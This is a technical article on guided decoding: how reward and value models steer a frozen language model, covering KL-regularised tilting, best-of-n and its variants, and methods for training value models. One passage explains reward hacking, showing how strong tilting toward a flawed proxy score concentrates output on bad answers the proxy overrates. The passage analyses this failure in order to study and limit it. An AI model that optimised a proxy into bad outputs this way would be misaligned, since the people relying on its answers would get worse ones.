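# Steering a language model with a separate value model during decoding

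## Generators, guides and the distribution they aim at

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text it has written so far. A sampling procedure draws one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Guided decoding is a family of methods that use a second model to score finished or unfinished answers. The scores influence which tokens are drawn or which whole answers are returned. The first model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its probabilities, do not change. Much of the literature calls this approach inference-time alignment or controlled decoding.

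The model that writes the answer is the generator, and π_ref stands for its probabilities. The separate model whose scores steer it is the guide. An unfinished answer, meaning the tokens so far, is a prefix. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that the generator produces a whole answer y of T tokens to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities:

π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) · π_ref(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π_ref(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

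A method can act on single tokens, or it can let the generator finish several answers and choose among them. Either way, it changes the distribution over whole answers. A method that acts on tokens can do this by adjusting logits. The network outputs one logit for each possible token, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one. Adding c to a token's logit therefore multiplies its probability by e^c before the rescaling.

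A toy generator produces A as its first token with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The more likely token, A, leads to a good answer with probability 0.25, while B leads to one with probability 0.75. A good answer has reward 1 and any other has reward 0, so the mean reward without a guide is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35.

### What a guide scores

A reward model takes a prompt x and a finished answer y and returns a number, r(x, y). To model human preference, developers typically train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes. For some tasks, a program can score the answer instead, by comparing the final result with the known solution or running tests on code.

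A value model takes a prefix and predicts how good the finished answer will be. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, in which the value V of a prefix is the average final reward when the generator itself writes the rest. The reward comes only when the answer ends. In the toy case, V(A) = 0.25 and V(B) = 0.75, and the value before any token is 0.35. A reward model has no proper score for the token A alone, because A is not yet an answer. The value also depends on the generator, so a generator that recovered more often from a poor start would give A a higher value. Value models learn from examples of how continuations turned out.

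Work on mathematical reasoning also uses process reward models, which score the steps of a partial solution. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes them as related to value functions and typically harder to learn than models that score only the outcome. A process reward model can disagree with a value model. For example, if the first line of a proof is correct but does not help complete the proof, a process reward model that checks correctness will pass it, while an accurate value model will give it a low score.

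Ordinary fine-tuning can use the same reward model to train the language model itself. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert notes that this training usually keeps a frozen copy of the starting model to measure how far the new model has moved from it. Afterwards the tuned model runs alone. Mudgal and colleagues note that fine-tuned models are efficient to run but leave little room to reconfigure the reward, whereas a guide is an add-on that users can swap or weaken when they run the model.

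### Reward against drift

Maximising reward alone is a poor aim for either route, for reasons Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If one answer scores higher than all others, the reward-maximising distribution puts all its probability on that answer, so the model always gives it. A better reward model would not help, because this happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They accept that in translation or summarisation a user may want only the single best output, but argue that the full distribution is still worth keeping, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor.

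The usual remedy is to charge for drift. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a steered distribution π has moved from the generator's own:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The divergence is the average, over the answers the steered system gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the steered system to its probability under the generator. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the steered system can give an answer that the generator never would. Forcing the toy generator to begin with B every time makes each answer that starts with B five times as likely, so the divergence is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats.

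The steered system should then maximise

λ · (mean reward under π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ, the guidance strength, works as an exchange rate: one extra unit of mean reward justifies up to λ nats of drift. Korbak and colleagues write the same objective with β = 1/λ in front of the divergence. Its unique solution is the tilted distribution,

π∗(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z

in which Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one substitution. Putting π∗ into the definition of the divergence shows that the objective equals ln Z − KL(π ‖ π∗). The first term does not depend on π and the second is smallest, at zero, exactly when π = π∗. The formula is older than language models. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace it to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s, and point out that sweeping λ from zero upwards traces the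 best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence.

For the toy generator, tilting multiplies the probability of both kinds of good answer by e^λ and then rescales.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 0.200 | 0.339 | 0.457 | 0.571 |
| A, bad | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.185 | 0 |
| B, good | 0.150 | 0.255 | 0.342 | 0.429 |
| B, bad | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0 |
| First token is B | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.358 | 0.429 |
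| Mean reward | 0.350 | 0.594 | 0.799 | 1 |
| KL (nats) | 0 | 0.123 | 0.424 | 1.050 |

As λ rises, each further gain in reward requires a larger increase in KL divergence from the generator. The first 0.24 of improvement adds 0.12 nats, and the last 0.20 adds more than 0.6. Even at unlimited strength, A remains the likelier opening, although B is three times as likely to lead to a good answer. This is because tilting preserves the generator's proportions among answers of equal reward, and more of its good answers begin with A (0.20) than with B (0.15). Always opening with B yields a mean reward of 0.75 at a divergence of 1.61 nats, whereas the tilted distribution reaches the same reward at λ ≈ 1.72 with a divergence of only 0.33 nats.

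The reward in the toy case is correct by construction, but a real guide supplies a proxy reward, a score meant to track the true reward, which is the quality people want. This gives a second reason to limit drift. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the penalty with learned preferences, gives one purpose of the penalty as keeping the model within the range where the reward model is valid. In its style-continuation tasks, human raters judged style, and the penalty also had to keep the text coherent by keeping the model close to the original. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) combines the two functions, describing the reference distribution as both a language prior and a trust region.

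*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example of how tilting amplifies a small error in the proxy. A generator almost always gives a good output, but gives a bad one with small probability ε. The proxy mistakenly rates the bad outputs above the good one by some margin. On ordinary samples the proxy looks accurate, since its average error is of the order of ε. But as λ grows, the tilted distribution concentrates on the bad outputs. With ε = 0.01 and a margin of 1, they make up more than half of it once λ passes about 4.6. Capping the divergence gives little protection here, because a distribution of only bad outputs diverges from the original by just ln 100, also about 4.6 nats. By comparison, Mudgal and colleagues treat divergences up to 10 as the range worth studying and report significant overfitting beyond it.

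Studies of fine-tuning suggest that drift also does harm outside the task, though the evidence only partly applies to guided decoding. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models on a new task and measured how much of their earlier ability they lost. The divergence from the starting model on the new task (computed in the opposite direction, averaging over the original model's outputs) predicted the loss well. A quadratic fit explained 96 percent of the variation in a small image classifier and 71 percent in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser link, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and one comparison in which a larger divergence did not accompany more forgetting. In guided decoding the generator is frozen, so it forgets nothing, and removing the guide restores the original model. Divergence is therefore best read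 here as a rough measure of how far the answers have moved from what the original model usually produces, since a given number of nats does not correspond to a fixed amount of damage.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution π∗ as a Bayesian posterior, with the generator as the prior and exp(λ r) as the evidence. Fine-tuning and guided decoding are then two ways of approximating the same target. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to bring the model's distribution close to π∗, while guided decoding aims to sample directly from something close to π∗. Either method may fail because the reward doesn't capture what people want, which makes the target wrong, or because the method approximates a good target poorly.

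Approximation is hard because Z sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, there are about 10^430 answers of 100 tokens. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that one could sample from π∗ exactly, one token at a time, if one knew the average of exp(λ r) over all the ways the generator might finish each prefix. Each next-token probability would be multiplied by the average for the prefix ending in that token, and the results rescaled. In the toy case at λ = 1, the averages are 1.43 after A and 2.29 after B, which changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.714 and 0.286, as in the table. For a real generator, this average is typically intractable, so practical systems learn an approximation or use a cruder score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026)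 therefore treats token-by-token guidance as a heuristic that need not reproduce the tilted distribution over full answers.

### From topic and sentiment to preferences and reasoning

The methods of 2019 to 2021 had more modest targets, such as topic, sentiment and toxicity, and mostly steered GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), attached a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier to GPT-2. Before each token, gradients from this attachment shifted the network's stored activations towards the desired attribute, leaving the weights unchanged. On its own, this procedure produced "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", so they added a KL term. PPLM was also slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, in *GeDi* (2020), timed it at 3.1 seconds per token on the largest GPT-2. Their own guide, a 345-million-parameter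 language model steering one of 1.5 billion, took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unguided model. The guide computes next-token probabilities twice, once for the wanted attribute and once for its opposite, then uses Bayes' rule to combine them into a class probability for every candidate token.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier on prefixes to predict whether the finished text would have the desired attribute. This classifier is a value model for a reward of 0 or 1. FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's prediction and rescales. In the toy case this gives B a probability of 0.429, which matches the table's last column because conditioning on success is the same as tilting without limit. On a test that required a second line to complete a Shakespeare couplet with correct metre, rhyme and sentence ending, FUDGE succeeded 44 percent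 of the time, compared with 21 percent for a fine-tuned model and 0 percent for PPLM. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the classifier with two small language models, one trained on non-toxic comments and the other on toxic ones. They subtracted the toxic model's logits from the non-toxic model's and added a multiple of the difference to the generator's logits. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations fell from 52 percent to about 12 percent, with some loss of fluency, and the smallest pair of guides did as well as the largest. The technique also worked on a version of GPT-3 for which they could see only the top 100 token probabilities.

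Later work kept the same basic methods but changed the reward. Mudgal and colleagues steered with rewards learned from human judgements of helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality, and Chittepu and colleagues used a separate cost model for harm, with its own budget. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) returns to gradients, this time from a preference reward model, and uses them to insert a few nudging tokens at selected positions. Later work also steers reasoning. Rohatgi and colleagues start from process verifiers, which are guides that judge partial solutions, and their experiments include writing test cases for Python programs. A rule can check whether a couplet rhymes, but a process verifier has to predict whether a partial solution is on the right track, and it can be wrong at every step.

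## Choosing among finished answers: best-of-n

Judging a finished answer is easier than judging a partial one, and best-of-n is the simplest way to steer with a reward model. For a prompt x, it works as follows:

1. Draw n finished answers y₁, …, yₙ independently from the generator.
2. Compute the reward r(x, yᵢ) of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest reward, choosing at random among any that tie.

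Best-of-n does not use the generator's weights or token probabilities, so it works even with a model available only through a text interface. Its only setting is n. At n = 1 the output is an ordinary sample from the generator, and larger values select more strongly for high reward.

### Win rate and drift

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact output distribution, assuming that the generator has finitely many possible answers and that no two have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh answer from the generator scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y when all n draws score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, so

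π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

If the scorer is perfect, the chosen answer beats one more fresh sample with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best. Four draws give a win rate of 80 percent and sixteen give 94 percent, but going from sixteen to thirty-two adds less than three points. Because of these diminishing returns, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats n as a trade-off between reward and the resources used for generation. With an imperfect scorer, the formula still gives how often the scorer rates the chosen answer higher than a fresh sample, but people may prefer the chosen answer less often than that.

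A similar argument gives the drift. Let u be an answer's rank, meaning the share of fresh samples that it beats. If each single answer is very unlikely, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the generator. The highest of n ranks falls below u with probability uⁿ, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers best-of-n returns, which is ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/n, and the result is

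KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾ ‖ π_ref) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers reported this formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound in general. If no answer has a probability above δ, the true value is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below the bound. The formula is therefore accurate for long free text, where even the most likely answer is rare, and loose when the generator keeps giving the same few answers. In their tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the gap was already clear at n ≈ 20 for questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Published curves that use the formula therefore overstate the divergence of best-of-n, and its actual trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as they show.

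With a perfect scorer, the toy generator from the first section is an extreme case of such repetition, because it has only good and bad answers. Best-of-n fails only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 0.65ⁿ. Breaking ties at random doesn't change the proportions among equally scored answers, so each group of them can count as a single answer and the bound still holds.

| n | Win rate without ties | KL bound (nats) | Toy case: chance of a good answer | Toy case: actual KL (nats) |
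|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.350 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 0.578 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 0.821 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 0.999 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 2.93 | 1.000 | 1.05 |

The bound keeps growing with n, but the actual divergence levels off at ln(1/0.35), or 1.05 nats. Once nearly every returned answer is good, further draws barely change the distribution of returned answers.

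### How close it comes to the tilted distribution

In the toy case, best-of-4 gives the same distribution as tilting at λ ≈ 2.15. Both raise the probability of all good answers by one factor and lower that of all bad answers by another. For any reward with only two values, best-of-n matches tilting at some λ. With more values the two methods differ, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while tilting also uses their size.

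The gap between best-of-n and the tilted distribution depends on what the reward measures. If the reward is an answer's rank, the mean reward is the win rate against the generator. Best-of-4 then reaches a win rate of 0.80 at a divergence of 0.636 nats, and the tilted distribution needs only slightly less, 0.617 nats, to reach the same win rate. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that win rate is the natural measure when people can only compare answers in pairs. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate if the reward model orders typical pairs nearly as the true reward does.

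The gap between best-of-n and tilting can be wide when the size of the reward matters. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers, with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The middle answer is only slightly better than the worst, but best-of-n uses only their ranking, so best-of-4 raises the middle answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.50. The best answer's probability rises only to 0.19. The mean reward is 0.239, at a divergence of 0.42 nats. Tilting reaches the same mean reward at 0.21 nats, because it leaves the middle answer's probability near 0.21 and raises the best answer's to 0.24. In this example, plain best-of-n comes close to the optimal curve only when n is around 50.

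Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the two distributions converge under strong assumptions: the generator draws every token independently from one fixed distribution, the reward is a sum of separate token scores, and the answer's length m goes to infinity. The KL divergence between them, divided by m, goes to zero, but the total divergence need not. The number of draws has to grow as e^(mδ), where δ is the drift allowed per token. For an answer of 200 tokens and a drift of 0.05 nats per token, that means about 22,000 draws. Their simulations are more encouraging for practice. With random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

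*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) relaxes the first assumption by letting each token depend on a limited number of earlier ones, with a reward that adds up scores of adjacent positions. The proof still doesn't cover a reward for the soundness of a whole argument. The paper also shows that, for a finite n and distinct scores, the match is exact only when the reward equals a constant plus (n − 1)/λ times ln u, which would be true of a real reward model only by accident. In that case exp(λ r) is proportional to uⁿ⁻¹, the same factor that best-of-n applies.

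### Soft best-of-n

A small change to the last step brings back the size of the scores. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and scores them as before, but then samples one of them, choosing answer i with probability

exp(λ r(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(λ r(x, yⱼ))

As λ approaches 0, soft best-of-n chooses uniformly among the candidates, so its output is an ordinary sample. As λ grows without limit, it becomes plain best-of-n (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). If λ stays fixed and n grows, the output approaches the tilted distribution. In the toy case with λ = 2, the tilted distribution gives a good answer with probability 0.80, and soft best-of-n reaches 0.67 with four draws and 0.78 with sixteen.

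For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the soft best-of-n output is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n. The bound is 0.09 nats at λ = 2 and n = 16, but at λ = 10 it takes about 55,000 draws to bring it down to 0.1 nats. Strong tilting concentrates the distribution on the best answers, which a small batch of candidates usually won't contain.

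Soft best-of-n has two settings to tune, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one. It runs plain best-of-n, but for each prompt it sets n to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its divergence from the generator exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same mean reward by at most 0.007 nats. The excess for fixed n = 4 is about 0.02 nats, so plain best-of-n already leaves little room for improvement on such scores. A separate λ helps more with rewards like the three-answer example, and when the user does not want to trust the highest score completely.

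### How well guides choose in practice

With a perfect scorer, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one draw is correct. With a learned scorer, the highest-scoring correct answer must also outscore every wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses how this depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers. If each draw is correct with probability p, a perfect scorer's failure rate falls roughly as e^(−np). If the learned scores for each group are normally distributed, the failure rate falls at best as a power of n, and if wrong answers' scores vary more than correct answers' scores, accuracy eventually drops as n grows.

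*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, without further training, as the guide for choosing among a software agent's attempts at a task. The guide reads two recorded attempts and rates each on a 20-point scale. Using only the most probable rating, as an ordinary judge would, produced ties in 27 percent of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Averaging all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, separates attempts that would otherwise tie. With this averaging, repeated ratings and several criteria, the guide preferred a successful attempt to a failed one about 78 percent of the time. The full system solved 86.5 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

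*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several guides on the same five attempts at each of 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five attempts passed in 50 tasks and none did in 3, so the choice mattered in only 36, and a perfect guide would solve 86. Kwok and colleagues' method solved 74 when it used written scores from GPT-5.6 Luna, and about 78 when it used the rating probabilities of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had also produced the attempts. Sun and colleagues' own guide, also built on GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 80. It lists what the task requires, then checks each requirement by running programs and inspecting files in the finished environment. The count of 80 is somewhat generous, because they counted a task as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place had passed. The written scores show why it is difficult to choose from a record alone, since 139 of the 180 attempts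 in the 36 tasks where the choice mattered scored between 0.45 and 0.55.

The results on question answering are less favourable. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) scored answers with a probe, a small model that reads the generator's internal activations. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the chosen answer was correct 77.8 percent of the time with both 16 and 32 draws, although the share of questions with at least one correct draw rose from 86.0 to 87.9 percent. Majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer and needs no guide, reached 77.1 percent with 32 draws. On a second benchmark, NQ-open, majority voting beat the probe by 49.2 to 45.8 percent. A useful guide has to beat majority voting, and some do so easily. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the learned verifier in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*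 (2026) chose wrongly in 3.1 percent of cases where the 32 draws included both correct and incorrect answers, compared with 24.7 percent for majority voting.

### Rare answers and late correction

The value model can only choose among answers that the generator produced. If each draw has probability p of being a good answer, it takes 1/p draws on average to get one. When p is small, a batch of 1/p draws has about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one good answer. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 3/p draws, or about 3,000 when p = 0.001.

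The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives the chance of at least one success in n draws on a single problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula overstates the benefit of sampling whenever problems differ in difficulty. If the generator has a 50 percent chance of solving half the problems on each attempt and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 25 percent. The formula then predicts that ten draws will solve 94 percent of the problems, but they solve just under 50 percent on average.

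Reaching a large divergence from the base model also takes many draws, because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The 10 nats that Mudgal and colleagues took as the upper end of the useful range would require about 60,000 draws. Stopping at the first answer above a threshold, which Beirami and colleagues analyse as "rewind-and-repeat", takes fewer draws on average. If no two answers have the same score and 40 percent pass the threshold, it matches the 80 percent win rate of best-of-4 with an average of 2.5 draws, but its divergence is 0.92 nats, compared with 0.64. Beirami and colleagues conclude that rewind-and-repeat gives more reward for the same computation, while best-of-n gives more for the same divergence.

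Neither procedure changes how the generator writes. The toy generator opens with A in 80 percent of its draws, however often A has led to a bad answer, and the guide can act only once each draw is complete. More generation is wasted as solutions get longer. If a solution takes ten steps and the generator gets each one right with probability 0.8, a whole solution is correct about 11 percent of the time, so getting one correct solution takes about 93 generated steps on average. With a perfect check after every step, redrawing only the failed steps would reduce that average to 12.5.

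## The value of an unfinished answer

Checking each step saves work only if the guide can evaluate an unfinished answer. A value model does this by predicting how the answer will turn out, but researchers define that prediction in two ways. Both kinds of prediction are often called "value", but they steer the generator differently.

### Expected reward and soft value

The usual value V is the average reward over the generator's own completions of a prefix s:

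V(s) = E[ r(x, y) | s ]

To steer with V, the decoder appends each candidate token to the prefix and computes V for the result. It then multiplies the token's probability by exp(λV) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, at each token, this rule maximizes λ times the expected gain in V minus the KL divergence of the next-token distribution from the base model's. They note that this per-token objective is more restrictive than the one over whole answers, whose solution is the tilted distribution.

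As Rohatgi and colleagues showed, reproducing the tilted distribution takes a different average:

W(s) = E[ exp(λ r(x, y)) | s ]

The tilted probability of a prefix is the sum of the tilted probabilities of all answers that begin with it. Each of those answers has probability π_ref(s) · π_ref(rest | s) · exp(λr) / Z, so the sum is π_ref(s) · W(s) / Z. Reweighting each token by the W of the prefix with that token added therefore gives exactly the tilted next-token distribution. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) prove this for any positive weighting of finished answers in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The soft value, V_λ(s) = (1/λ) ln W(s), expresses W on the same scale as the reward.

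For the toy generator at λ = 2, the two definitions give these results:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Expected reward V | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Multiplier exp(2V) | 1.65 | 4.48 |
| Probability when steered by V | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Soft value V₂ | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Multiplier W | 2.60 | 5.79 |
| Probability when steered by W | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The difference arises because V(A) = 0.25 is the expected reward if the generator continues unguided, but the guide keeps steering after the first token. Under the tilted distribution, answers that open with A are good 71 percent of the time and answers that open with B 96 percent, so B's advantage shrinks from 0.50 to 0.25. The later steering also adds divergence from the generator, about 0.47 nats after A and 0.16 after B. The soft value is the mean reward of the tilted continuation minus this divergence divided by λ, which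 is 0.71 − 0.23 for A and 0.96 − 0.08 for B. The gap between the soft values is therefore 0.40, smaller than the 0.50 gap between the expected rewards. Steering by V favours B too strongly at the first token, when later steering could supply part of the improvement with less divergence. V would be the right choice if the guide acted only on the first token.

The gap widens as the guidance strength λ increases. At λ = 1, both values give B a probability of about 0.29. The probabilities are 0.75 and 0.42 at λ = 5, and 0.97 and 0.43 at λ = 10.

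The two values can also disagree about which token is better. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a left branch that always earns 0.1 and a right branch where the generator earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. Expected reward is higher for the left branch, at 0.1 compared with 0.05. The soft value is higher for the right branch once λ exceeds about 1.4, because guidance that strong can make the rare success much more likely. As λ grows without limit, the reward approaches 0.1 when steering by expected reward and 1 when steering by soft value.

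In experiments on mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter guide steered 8-billion-parameter Llama models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama 3 alone solved 69.1 percent. Expected-reward guidance raised this to 77.8 percent at a divergence of 6.39 nats, and Q♯, which uses the soft value, reached 78.4 percent at 2.65 nats. With Llama 3.1 on the harder MATH benchmark, expected-reward guidance scored 45.3 percent at 26.8 nats, and Q♯ scored 46.7 percent at 8.69 nats. In both tests, Q♯ was slightly more accurate than expected-reward guidance and had less than half the divergence. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of value, since Q♯ also used a different training loss and different training text.

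When the reward is 0 or 1, one trained model can supply both values. If p is the predicted chance of success, then V = p and W = 1 − p + p·e^λ. For example, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether the finished answer will be safe, and uses its output as an expected reward. For a graded reward, the mean is not enough to determine the soft value, because a certain reward of 0.1 and a one-in-ten chance of 1 have the same mean but different soft values. Zhou and colleagues propose predicting the whole distribution of final rewards, divided into bins, so that the same network gives the soft value at any λ.

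### Learning from sampled outcomes

The most direct way to train a value model takes three steps:

1. Draw answers from the generator and score each one when it is finished.
2. Label every prefix of an answer with that answer's final reward.
3. Fit the model to the labels by minimising the squared error.

The labels are crude, since in the toy case the prefix A has label 1 in a quarter of the samples and 0 in the rest. But a prediction v for A has an average squared error of 0.25(1 − v)² + 0.75v², which is smallest at v = 0.25, the expected reward. Mudgal and colleagues call this method CD-FUDGE, after Yang and Klein's FUDGE. They prove that, under regularity assumptions, training on these labels converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true values.

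Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) reach the same result for mathematics in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. They label every step with the correctness of the final answer, which trains the value model to predict the probability of a correct answer without anyone marking individual steps. They tested it on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A correctly calculated first step can still leave three numbers that cannot make 24. The generator solved 11 percent of the puzzles when it always took the most likely token, and 11.7 percent with majority voting over 100 attempts. Step-by-step search with the value model solved 78.7 percent.

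In long answers, almost every prefix occurs only once in the training data, so the network must average over prefixes it treats as similar, and the amount of data matters. Zhou and colleagues found that training on all the prefixes of each continuation, instead of just one, raised accuracy from 80.5 to 82.3 percent on GSM8K validation problems and from 64.5 to 67.4 percent on MATH. Replacing squared error with a loss suited to pass-or-fail outcomes accounted for 0.9 and 2.0 points in the same tests.

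The same procedure can learn W directly if the label is exp(λr) instead of r, but strong guidance makes this harder. At λ = 10, a failure has label 1 and a success has label 22,026, so a few successes dominate the squared error. Learning the success probability and converting it to W afterwards avoids these extreme labels.

The answers should come from the generator itself, because the regression learns the average outcome for whoever wrote them. Generating new answers takes computation, so some developers use existing text instead. The value model in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) learns from two public collections of prompts and responses, and a reward model provides the scores. Simple regression on such data would estimate how well the original writers tend to finish from a prefix, and the generator may do better or worse.

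### Learning from the next prediction

Bellman updates, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, can use answers from other writers and still learn the generator's value. They rely on a consistency rule. The value of a prefix equals the average value one token later, weighted by the generator's probabilities:

V(s) = Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · V(s, z)

At the end of the answer, V equals the reward. W obeys the same rule, with exp(λr) at the end.

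Mudgal and colleagues' CD-Q method turns the rule into a training target. For each prefix in the data, it computes the value model's current predictions for all possible next tokens, averages them, weighted by the generator's probabilities, and moves the prediction for the prefix towards that average. The optimiser treats the target as fixed during each update. The training text can come from any source because the generator's probabilities supply the correct weights, but training needs access to those probabilities. However, every target except the last is a prediction. Information about the reward enters at the end of an answer and reaches earlier prefixes only through repeated updates, which also spread any prediction errors. Zhou and colleagues avoid this kind of training because it is known to be unstable in deep networks.

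Changing the average in the update changes the value the model learns. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) use an expectile loss, an asymmetric squared error that pulls predictions above the mean and towards the best available outcome. They had planned to train a language model's weights using the learned values, but this proved somewhat unstable, so they used the values to adjust the token probabilities of an ordinary supervised model instead.

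Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, go further and replace the average with a maximum, so that a prefix is worth as much as its best completion. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The second prefix has the higher expected reward, 4 to 0, but only the first can lead to the best answer. They conclude that a value should not depend on the generator it is meant to improve.

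The soft value already handles this example, preferring the prefix with the chance of 6 whenever λ is above about 0.34. It approaches V as λ goes to zero and the best-completion value as λ goes to infinity. At moderate strengths, the best-completion value leaves out how hard the best completion is to reach. In the toy case it is 1 for both A and B, because both can lead to a good answer, so it gives no guidance on the first token. In its developers' own tests on summaries of Reddit posts, guidance with the best-completion value earned an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.15 for expected-reward guidance and 0.98 for the unguided generator. Their model also learned from human preference pairs rather than samples from the generator, so the result doesn't show how much using the maximum contributed.

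### Values left over from fine-tuning

Some training runs produce a value model as a by-product. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for fine-tuning, trains a critic alongside the language model. The critic predicts the reward from each prefix, and the optimiser uses the predictions to work out which tokens did better than expected. Developers usually discard the critic after training, but Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Throw Away Your Value Model!*, keep it to guide a tree search during decoding.

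Zhou and colleagues point out that a critic's target keeps changing during training because the critic follows the model being tuned. By the end, its values reflect how the tuned model would continue, so they suit a decoder that steers that model but are a poor match for the original generator. Suppose tuning turns the toy generator into the tilted distribution at λ = 2. A critic that predicts only reward then gives 0.71 after A and 0.96 after B. Using those values to steer the original generator at λ = 2 gives B a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.36.

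The result changes if training also penalizes the model for drift at every token, as in the version of PPO that *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes. The critic then predicts reward minus the penalty for future drift. If the model has reached the tilted distribution, this prediction is exactly the soft value, and B gets its correct 0.36. Real training only approximates that distribution, and getting a critic this way requires the reinforcement learning run that guided decoding usually avoids.

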